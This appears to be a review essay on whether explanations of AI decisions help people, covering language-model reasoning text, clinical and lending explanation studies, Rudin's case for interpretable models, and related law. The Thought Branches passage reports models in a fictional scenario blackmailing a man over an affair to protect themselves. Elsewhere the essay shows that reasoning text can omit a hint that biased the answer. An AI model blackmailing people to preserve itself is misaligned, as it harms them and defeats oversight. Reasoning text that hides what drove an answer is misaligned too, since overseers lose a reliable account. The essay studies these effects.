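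Cabitza and colleagues (2025) gave ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and the clinicians were more accurate than with a single prediction. Comparing the two arguments probably didn't save them any effort. The evidence may have helped by giving them a specific reason to doubt the AI's answer. With so few participants, the result needs repeating, but it suggests that making the AI's answers easier to check isn't the only way to reduce over-reliance.

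It also matters whether checking an explanation tells people if the answer is right. Checking a route through a maze does. People who saw the two-feature apartment formula could easily check its sum, but not whether the price was right.

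## Reading the reasoning text of language models

Before they answer a question, many of the language models behind chatbots write out steps, sometimes pages of them, that restate the problem, try a calculation or go back over a possible mistake. Developers have models write this reasoning text because it makes the final answers more accurate. But it reads like a person working through a problem, so people easily take it for an account of how the model reached its answer. Such an account would be very useful, since a large language model performs billions of calculations for every word and nobody can follow them.

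If the text is a true account, readers should be able to tell which steps led to which others. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether they can. Like the what-if task on small networks, the test measures causal reasoning about the model, but here the researchers changed the model's earlier sentences.

### Deleting one sentence

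The language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each solved 15 grade-school arithmetic problems. To test whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, the researchers deleted only the earlier one and had the model write the later sentence again. They set the models to always pick the most likely next word, so random variation couldn't cause a difference. Another language model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original, and the researchers used only clear cases, where the two were either nearly identical in meaning or completely different.

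They then gave 50 multiple-choice questions to 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree and paid high scorers a bonus. Each question showed the problem, the text so far, and a target sentence. The options were four earlier sentences, and the correct answer was the only one whose deletion would have changed the target. People also saw how the changed target would have begun.

Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would score 25%. The best participant scored 48%. A background in science or technology, experience with AI, and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

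One question is about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and how many metres he runs in total. In outline, the model's text begins:

1. (A) James is doing sprints.
2. (B) He runs three sprints three times a week, and each is 60 metres.
3. The goal is to find the weekly total.
4. (C) "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
5. (D) The place to start is with the parts of the problem.
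6. Each session has three sprints, and there are three sessions a week.

The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is C, although B is tempting because it is the only option that contains this figure. C may have led the model to list the facts one by one, even though it looks like filler. Without C, the model wrote a plan instead, and its next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find".

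### What a deletion misses

Deleting B took no information away from the model, because the problem also gave the length of a sprint and the model could still read it. Similarly, in a question about sheep, most people chose a sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The target sentence does use that fact, but the text repeats it just before the target, so deleting the first mention changed nothing and the answer counted as wrong. People who looked for the source of the information had a sensible idea of what the model was using, but the test measured whether deleting a sentence changed the target.

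The sentence immediately before the target often matters most, but the method also can't test that sentence, because a model tends to write its last sentence again when it is removed.

A deletion can change a later sentence without changing the result. In a question about dance classes, the target sentence was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." After the deletion, the model began to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead, which also gives 4. In a question about the price of 16 glasses, deleting the opening words "Okay, let's see" removed a later "Wait, is that right?", but the text before that point already contained the correct total of $64. The researchers regenerated only the target sentence, so they don't know how often a deletion would have changed the final answer. Such changes would probably have been rare, because the problems were so easy that both models had solved all of them.

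Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's, the latter worse than guessing. The gap may mean that some models write more understandable text than others, but there were only about 25 questions for each model, so a few awkward ones could account for much of it. Having so few questions also means that the small overall margin over guessing is weak evidence of how people would do with other texts, even though 80 people took the test.

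Levy and colleagues conclude that the story people see in the text differs fundamentally from the model's process. Their results support a narrower claim, that people are bad at predicting how a model's next sentence will change when an earlier one is missing. This is still a failure of causal reasoning about the model, and participants knew exactly what the question meant. But the results don't show that participants misunderstood where the answer came from.

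### Measuring the effect on the answer

No other team seems to have given the same test to new readers. The closest follow-up, by Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, deals with several of these problems, although its readers were language models instead of people. The researchers stopped a model's text at each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step's importance is

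P(original answer, given the text up to and including the step) − P(original answer, given only the text before it).

This measures the effect on the final answer. It averages over many attempts, so one odd sentence matters little. Few steps are important by this measure. In the main test, on a small model, only about 2% of steps changed the probability by ten percentage points or more.

Two steps from a geometry problem show how hard it is to tell from the text which steps affect a model's answer. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and in the second, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first step didn't change the probability of the original answer. The second raised it from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to a wrong sign. Du and colleagues call the two steps indistinguishable from the text alone. That seems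 a little strong, since the second names a specific place to look, and a careful reader might well have picked it.

Still, language models that read the texts and rated each step did badly. The best one scored about a ninth of the ceiling, which is the score that a repeat of the measurement itself would get. Models trained specifically for the task reached about half of the ceiling on texts that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10–20% of it on texts that ended in a right one. Even a reader with thousands of worked examples may therefore be unable to find the important steps in a correct solution.

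Easy problems, including those from the collection that Levy and colleagues used, had fewer important steps. The participants in that study may have been looking for causes in texts where almost no step affected the answer. Nearly every text for competition problems had at least one important step, so those problems would make a better test for people.

This measure can also miss steps that matter. Suppose a model has to work out one part of a long logical expression and always gets that part right. Writing down the result doesn't change the probability of the final answer, so the step's measured importance is zero, even though a mistake there could have made the answer wrong.

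Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that models often write a deleted idea again later, which is another reason to distrust a single deletion. In one of the arithmetic questions, about a file download, the researchers deleted a sentence about breaking the problem into parts, and the model's next words were "Let me break it down step by step." They therefore kept regenerating the text until the idea no longer reappeared, and only then measured the effect on the outcome.

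They tried this on a fictional scenario in which models threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. Some of the texts contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These sentences were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail, although a reader would probably take them for the motive. Sentences that laid out a plan were hard to remove and had a much larger effect.

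This makes it a little less surprising that a planning sentence was the right answer in the question about James. But the plans in the blackmail texts were specific, while "let me break this down" could introduce almost anything.

Tests on a model's internal workings support the same conclusion. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the links between steps suggested by the wording with the effect of blocking the model's access to an earlier step, and the two did not match well. The distance between steps explained most of the correlation that did appear.

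### A valid route that the model may not have taken

In a second paper, *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of what reasoning text is, if it is not an account of the model's reasoning. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would write down what you needed to continue, such as intermediate results, but not every calculation you did in your head, and you might use abbreviations that only you understand. Someone who walked in later could misread the board, even though you had used it to reach the right answer.

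Their mathematical example is the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, known as the Catalan numbers. One way to get 42 is to multiply the earlier numbers in pairs, from opposite ends, and add the results:

(1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42.

Another rule multiplies the latest number by a factor that depends only on its position. The factor here is 3, and 14 × 3 = 42. Programs using either rule would print the same list, so a reader who knows one of the rules can confirm that 42 is correct, but nobody can tell from the list which rule a program used. The difference would matter if the 5 were missing, because a program that adds up the pairs could not compute 42 without it, while one that multiplies by 3 would need only the 14.

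Checking a language model's answer is also different from knowing how the model produced it. A reader can check a written solution even if the text doesn't record the model's calculations. If every step follows from the one before, the conclusion is right. A mistake in the solution is a good reason to doubt the answer.

Reasoning text can also leave out the main influence on an answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a note that a professor favoured it. They selected reasoning texts that reached that answer without mentioning the hint, then pasted the opening sentences under the same question with the hint removed. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had apparently biased many small choices in the reasoning, such as which facts came up and whether the model went back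 to check. A reader who knew the subject might have noticed a weak step, but couldn't have learned about the hint from the text.

An experiment with 50 people suggests that finding an error in a model's reasoning text is a different skill from identifying the step that led most directly to its answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted a single error in some of a model's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. When the solutions were plain step-by-step text, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct solutions. But when asked which step led most directly to the answer, they agreed with each other only modestly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

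The first figure probably overstates how well people find errors in plain text. Each participant checked only one plain text, and fewer than half of those texts seem to have contained an error. Participants also saw the same problem solved in five other formats, some of them without errors, so they could have found the mistake by comparison. People did worse on at least one measure with more elaborate formats. With the most popular format, which starts with a plan and then carries it out, they reported errors in 19.2% of correct solutions and found only 57.1% of real errors.

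Reading a model's explanation also does little to help people predict its other answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a variation. They were right 61.4% of the time without its explanation and 63.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant changed a correct prediction about police officers after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

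### Radiologists with and without the steps

If people can use a model's reasoning text to check its answers, the text should help them make decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients, using a short description and one or two scans for each patient. One group worked alone, and the other three got advice from GPT-4. Of these three, one group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and the third saw a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

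| GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The gain from step-by-step explanations was statistically significant, while the other two gains could be due to chance. The step-by-step group scored 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only a diagnosis (p = 0.04).

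The table doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' view that the steps helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong. Such help would be the best evidence so far for reasoning text, but radiologists with the steps followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone. They followed them much less often than the group with the list, but the list may have done harm by making other possibilities seem unlikely.

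The step-by-step group also received more accurate advice, because asking GPT-4 for steps raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. Since radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, this increase could account for as much as four or five of the 7.2 points. To try to correct for this, the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, and the step-by-step group still did better. But when they kept only the patients for whom GPT-4 had been equally right or wrong in every format, the steps had no significant effect. They point out that this second analysis drops the cases where advice could make the most difference. It also uses fewer cases, which makes an effect harder to detect.

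Another result suggests that the radiologists didn't rely much on the steps. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was wrong. They may simply have recognised that the diagnosis was right.

### Explanations written to persuade

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to give its prediction first and explain it afterward. The explanation therefore could not have affected the prediction or been a record of how the model reached it. The researchers also varied the tone, asking for a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

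The 320 participants each made 20 decisions about either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time. Some participants saw only its predictions, and the others also saw explanations in one of the three tones.

None of the explanations made a detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), which agrees with the near-zero average in the pooled studies of explanations. They did affect how often people followed the model, but not as the researchers had predicted. Compared with predictions alone, neutral explanations produced the clearest increase (p = 0.03), so an explanation doesn't need to be exaggerated for people to follow the model more. The increase from persuasive explanations was weaker (p = 0.09) and tapered off for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people noticed the exaggeration.

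Relying more on GPT-4o should have helped a little, since it was usually right. If people followed it in five more cases out of every hundred, whether or not it was right, they would make about two more correct decisions, an effect a study could easily miss. But when the researchers looked at right and wrong predictions separately, they found that explanations had increased agreement with the wrong ones at least as much as with the right ones. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

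### When readers can't solve the problem themselves

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the raw text that a reasoning model writes before it answers, which neither of these experiments used, and compared it with several alternatives. They note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary instead of the raw text, so they tested summaries too. High-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek-R1 had correctly answered difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers chose questions so that half of the model's answers were wrong, and paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgment.

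| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the raw reasoning text increased acceptance of right answers and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. That result doesn't support their conclusion that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is right. The gap between the two acceptance rates, the measure of discernment used earlier, was 21 points with the raw text, 21 with arguments for and against, and 6 with the answer alone. Each group had only 25 people, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Over-reliance remained high, since people shown the raw text still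 accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

The researchers also asked whether each text had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 56.5% of the raw reasoning texts, the lowest share of any format, and for 83% of the one-sided arguments, the highest share. A different model had written those arguments afterward.

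## Choosing between interpretable and opaque models in courts, lending and medicine

Rudin would avoid misleading explanations in high-stakes decisions by using only models that people can read. Her argument has five steps:

1. Every post-hoc explanation of an opaque model is wrong in some cases.
2. People who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation, or the model it describes.
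3. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because people can see what it computes.
4. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or income, interpretable models usually predict about as well as opaque ones.
5. An opaque model therefore sacrifices understanding for little or no accuracy, which is a bad exchange when a mistake could cost someone their freedom or their health.

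Step 2 seems too strong, since advice that is wrong one time in ten can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians who work with an AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. The average benefit in the pooled experiments was close to zero, so any such benefit is probably small. But if step 4 is true, Rudin hardly needs step 2, because there is little reason to accept an approximate explanation when an equally accurate model comes with an exact one.

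In the apartment-price experiments, visible weights made a bad prediction harder to catch. This doesn't refute the argument, because none of its five steps depends on how well people use a readable model. It does weaken one of Rudin's supporting points, that a judge with a transparent risk score could see what the score leaves out and allow for it.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions and still be wrong about what caused them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, the commercial score that American courts use, of racial bias. Its journalists had built a simple model that used race to imitate the scores. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the records, so an imitation can use race to match COMPAS even if COMPAS doesn't use it. She thinks COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations, but outsiders can't check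 because the formula is secret.

### Three rules and 130 questions

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether courts need a secret score at all. Rudin was a member of the team. They used ProPublica's records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, and predicted who would face a new criminal charge within two years of getting a COMPAS score. Their program searches for a rule list, a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. It chooses the list with the lowest value of

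share of wrong predictions + 0.005 × number of rules.

An extra rule is therefore worth adding only if it corrects the predictions for at least half a percent of the people in each training set, or about 31 of 6,217. The program also proves that no other list made from the same conditions would have a lower total.

The team ran it ten times, holding back a different tenth of the records for testing each time. Most runs produced essentially this list:

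- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
- For everyone else, predict no new charge.

| Method | Information it needs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Answers to more than 130 questions | 66.0% |
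| Rule lists | Age, sex and number of earlier offences | 66.5% |
| Predicting "no new charge" for everyone | None | 54% |

Accuracy typically varied by almost two percentage points between test sets, so the half-point difference is too small to be meaningful. A two-rule list that left out sex also did about as well as COMPAS.

The comparison gives the rule lists a slight advantage, because the program fitted them to records from the same county, while experts designed COMPAS without fitting it to these records. Angelino and colleagues also had to convert COMPAS's ten-point scale into a yes or no, which loses information.

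COMPAS is also a poor test of whether complexity improves predictions because, as Rudin notes, it is secret but apparently not complicated. The comparison mostly shows that courts gain nothing from the secrecy. The team also fitted other methods to the same records, and these give better evidence about complexity. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did no better than the rule lists.

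Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes made when filling them in. Rudin supposes that staff enter 1% of the answers wrongly. If the errors are independent, a form with 130 answers has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one, compared with about 3% for a form with three answers.

A defence lawyer can find specific things to dispute in the rule list within a minute, though this doesn't make the list fair. It predicts a new charge for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. It also wrongly predicts new charges for black defendants more often than for white ones, as COMPAS does. Because the list uses so little information, Angelino and colleagues can suggest a reason, which is that black defendants in these records were younger on average and had more earlier offences (4.4 against 2.6).

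The list doesn't show what would stop someone from reoffending. Angelino and colleagues warn against using their lists to make policy, because "they are not causal models". A new charge also depends on where the police look for crime, so even a model that predicted charges perfectly wouldn't perfectly predict offences.

### How much accuracy an opaque model adds

New charges may be so hard to predict that no model predicts them well, so a tie would be unsurprising. Rudin also describes a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO required entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted the defaults just as well, and one of them won a prize. In another of her examples, a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the models revealed faults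 in the data and false assumptions about the data, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin argues that simple models can match complex ones in accuracy because many different models usually fit a limited set of records almost equally well. The more of these models there are, the likelier it is that at least one is simple enough to understand. She calls this collection of good models the Rashomon set and suspects that it is often large. But her argument doesn't guarantee an understandable model for any particular problem, and finding one can be difficult.

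Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured both accuracy and people's understanding. They fitted three kinds of opaque model and four kinds of interpretable model to two public datasets. The models predicted which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring, and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. The researchers assumed that the school and the assessors could each reach only a quarter of the cases, so they also measured how many of the pupils or houses in each model's top-ranked quarter actually failed or sold for at least $645,000.

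| Measure | Best opaque model | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils: all predictions | 89% right | 88% right |
| Pupils: highest-ranked quarter | 77% right | 77% right |
| Houses: all predictions | 89% right | 88% right |
| Houses: highest-ranked quarter | 85% right | 78% right |

Three of the four comparisons support Rudin. The fourth shows why overall accuracy can be the wrong measure. If assessors visited a quarter of the 21,613 houses, a difference of seven percentage points would mean that about 380 more of their visits went to the right houses.

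More recent work on tabular data gives mixed evidence on whether interpretable models are less accurate. Kruschel and colleagues (2025), some of whom also ran the bicycle-forecasting experiment, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Also in 2025, Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN in *Nature*. This tabular foundation model is a large neural network, already trained on millions of artificial tables, that can make predictions for a new table without the usual fitting. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat earlier methods by a wide margin.

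Rudin wrote before such models existed, so step 4 may be less true now. However, an average over many benchmarks may not hold for a particular bank or court. No model can extract information that the records don't contain, and the simple features may already capture most of the useful information in the Broward County records. The sensible course is to fit both kinds of model to the data in question and measure the gap between them.

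Even when an opaque model is better, a readable one can be worth using if people catch enough additional mistakes by reading it. The pneumonia researchers did, but participants in the apartment experiments did not.

### Readable models that confused people

For the second half of their study, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. Each person used one opaque model (a random forest, with or without SHAP attributions) and one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear formula). For each model, they predicted its output for one pupil or house, then picked the feature they thought mattered most to the model overall.

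People did about equally well with opaque and interpretable models on both tasks, with no statistically significant difference. They rated the interpretable models as more confusing. The housing tree was especially misleading, since fewer than a third of the people who saw it picked the right feature. Many chose the one at the top of the diagram, even though the researchers had told them which features mattered most.

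This looks like strong evidence against step 1 of the claim, that people understand complex models less well, but an opaque model could pass this test easily. A teacher can often predict the output by guessing which pupils will fail. Slack and colleagues ruled out this shortcut by using features with no meaning. Bell and colleagues also gave everyone an overview of which features mattered, so even the random forest wasn't completely opaque. And each participant made only one prediction per model, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

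Their results still give reason for caution about step 4 of the claim, which recommends preferring interpretable models. A tree diagram or a formula is interpretable only to someone who knows how to read it, and the participants came from the professions that would use such a system.

### Images and free text

Nearly all the evidence for interpretable models comes from tabular data. A short list of rules about pixels wouldn't help anyone, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. For doctors' notes, a short list of rules about words doesn't work as well as a large language model.

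Rudin's proposal for images is a network that compares parts of a picture with examples. To identify a bird, it finds patches that resemble patches from its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It then adds up the similarities, giving each one a weight, and picks the species with the highest total. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones that researchers built them from. Unlike a heatmap, the matched patches are part of the calculation. (Rudin shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for the label "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.)

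This makes the model only partly readable. A person can check the final sum but can't follow how the neural network scores the similarity of two patches. They may assume that two heads match in shape when the network has matched their colour.

A designer could instead have a network turn an X-ray or a page of notes into named findings, such as fluid in the left lung, and combine them in a points score. A doctor could then correct any wrong finding. But the score would miss anything the list of findings left out, and people would still rely on an opaque model for the hardest part of the work, identifying the findings.

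### Aspirin and the case for testing

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine shouldn't require an explanation of how a model reaches its predictions, because it doesn't require one of how a treatment works. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes involved, but doctors usually know far less. They prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone understood how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium, they are still uncertain how it stabilises mood.

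Doctors have also relied on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that in a field like this, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible account of causes. He calls a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" that would leave some patients undiagnosed.

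London takes the pneumonia case as a warning against using a model for a question it can't answer, whereas most people who cite the case take it as an argument for readable models. He worries that readable models encourage this mistake, because people who see a plausible association may take it for a cause they can act on. The office-plant experiments support his worry, although they used explanations of an opaque system.

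The comparison with aspirin depends on how the model is tested. A drug trial measures what happens to patients *because* they take the drug. A test on old hospital records only measures whether predictions match outcomes, and a model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have passed. London asks for more than this, namely trials that compare a system with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and rules that limit each system to the task it was tested on. Afroogh and colleagues make a similar proposal, in which qualified experts certify a system's performance and nobody has to rely on post-hoc explanations.

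A proper trial would probably have exposed the asthma problem, but perhaps only after some patients had died. Reading the model first, when possible, is cheaper and safer. Trial results also go out of date faster for models than for drugs. Aspirin is the same chemical everywhere, but Rudin notes that a model's accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment.

Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, describe an opaque system that did go through a randomised trial. The software listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher if the patient seems to be in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of these cases on their own. On recordings of past calls, the software recognised more of them, and faster. In the trial, however, dispatchers who got the alerts didn't recognise significantly more cases than those who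 didn't, because they rarely acted adequately on the alerts.

So accuracy on past cases, which is often all people mean by validation, did not help patients here. Amann and colleagues suspect the dispatchers didn't trust the software. It raised many false alarms, and it didn't show how likely an alert was to be correct or which part of the conversation had triggered it.

The false alarms alone might explain a lot. Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 calls are cardiac arrests, and that the software detects 85 of them and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other calls. That makes 85 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so a dispatcher who had learned to doubt the alerts would be right about 70% of the time. Highlighting the words that triggered an alert might help the dispatcher tell within seconds whether it is correct, but the trial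 didn't test that.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a convincing case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The Danish software does not act on its own, because the dispatcher always makes the decision. This protected patients from the software's false alarms, but it also meant they benefited little from its correct ones.

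### Judges are hard to read too

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a car without its owner's consent and received a six-year sentence, partly because the risk-assessment software COMPAS rated him as likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that nobody could tell him how COMPAS had reached that rating, though he couldn't directly observe the judge's reasoning either. The state's supreme court rejected the appeal in 2016 but required warnings to judges about the score's limitations.

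Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, offer a reason people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque humans. In each of three experiments, they asked about 400 people how well they understood the way either a human or an algorithm reaches a judgement, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half of the participants first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to show people how little they know.

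| Decision-maker | Rating before explaining | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing a defendant | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing a video interview | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading a scan | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People started out far more confident that they understood the humans, but most of that difference disappeared once they had tried to explain the process. Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume another person does much the same. In a further experiment that supports this, participants who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist overestimated their understanding of radiologists much less.

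People rated their own understanding in these results, so the ratings don't show how well anyone can predict a judge. A lawyer who has appeared before the same judge for ten years may predict her rulings quite well. But the results undermine the intuition that replacing a person with an opaque model always means losing an understanding we had.

Even if human judgement is as hard to inspect as Bonezzi and colleagues suggest, that doesn't make opaque models acceptable. A judge can answer questions about a case, and a higher court can examine the reasons she gives, even if they don't fully explain how she decided. A flaw in a model also affects everyone it scores, not just the people in one courtroom, as a judge's odd habits do. If human judgement is that hard to inspect, a rule list that anyone can check might even be an improvement on it.

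### What the law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders in the United States to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state the specific, principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low, and the rule makes no exception for complicated models.

Under the official commentary on the rule, a lender must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why that factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The law therefore requires a true statement about the model but leaves applicants to infer how the factor affected the decision. They may guess wrong about which way to change a feature, as people did when they read feature attributions.

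A lender that uses a points score can read the reasons for a decision directly from the score. A lender that uses an opaque model has to choose an attribution method to produce reasons. These methods often give conflicting results, so two lenders with identical models could give the same applicant different reasons.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Rudin complained that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered that question in February 2025, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

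The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. Even a readable formula may not be a sufficient explanation, because the customer still has to be able to follow it.

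The court suggested that a company could tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the experiments on Tom's salary suggest that some people will take it as advice. Companies could easily add a short warning like the one in those experiments.

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many that assess creditworthiness, sort emergency calls, or help police estimate whether someone will reoffend. Such a system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, though the Act doesn't require the model itself to be interpretable. The people overseeing the system must be able to overrule it and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A person seriously affected by a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the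 main elements of the decision.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028, and the Act will take full effect that year, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules that have applied since 2 August 2026 include a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but this doesn't help them understand its decisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the amendments more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only given itself more time.

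None of these laws goes as far as Rudin's proposal to ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. "Equally well" is hard to define. On the King County houses, a company selling an opaque model could cite its seven-point lead in the highest-ranked quarter, while a critic could cite the one-point difference in overall accuracy. Rudin's weaker proposal avoids this dispute by only requiring companies to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Companies would then have to try at least one interpretable method, and buyers could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth having.
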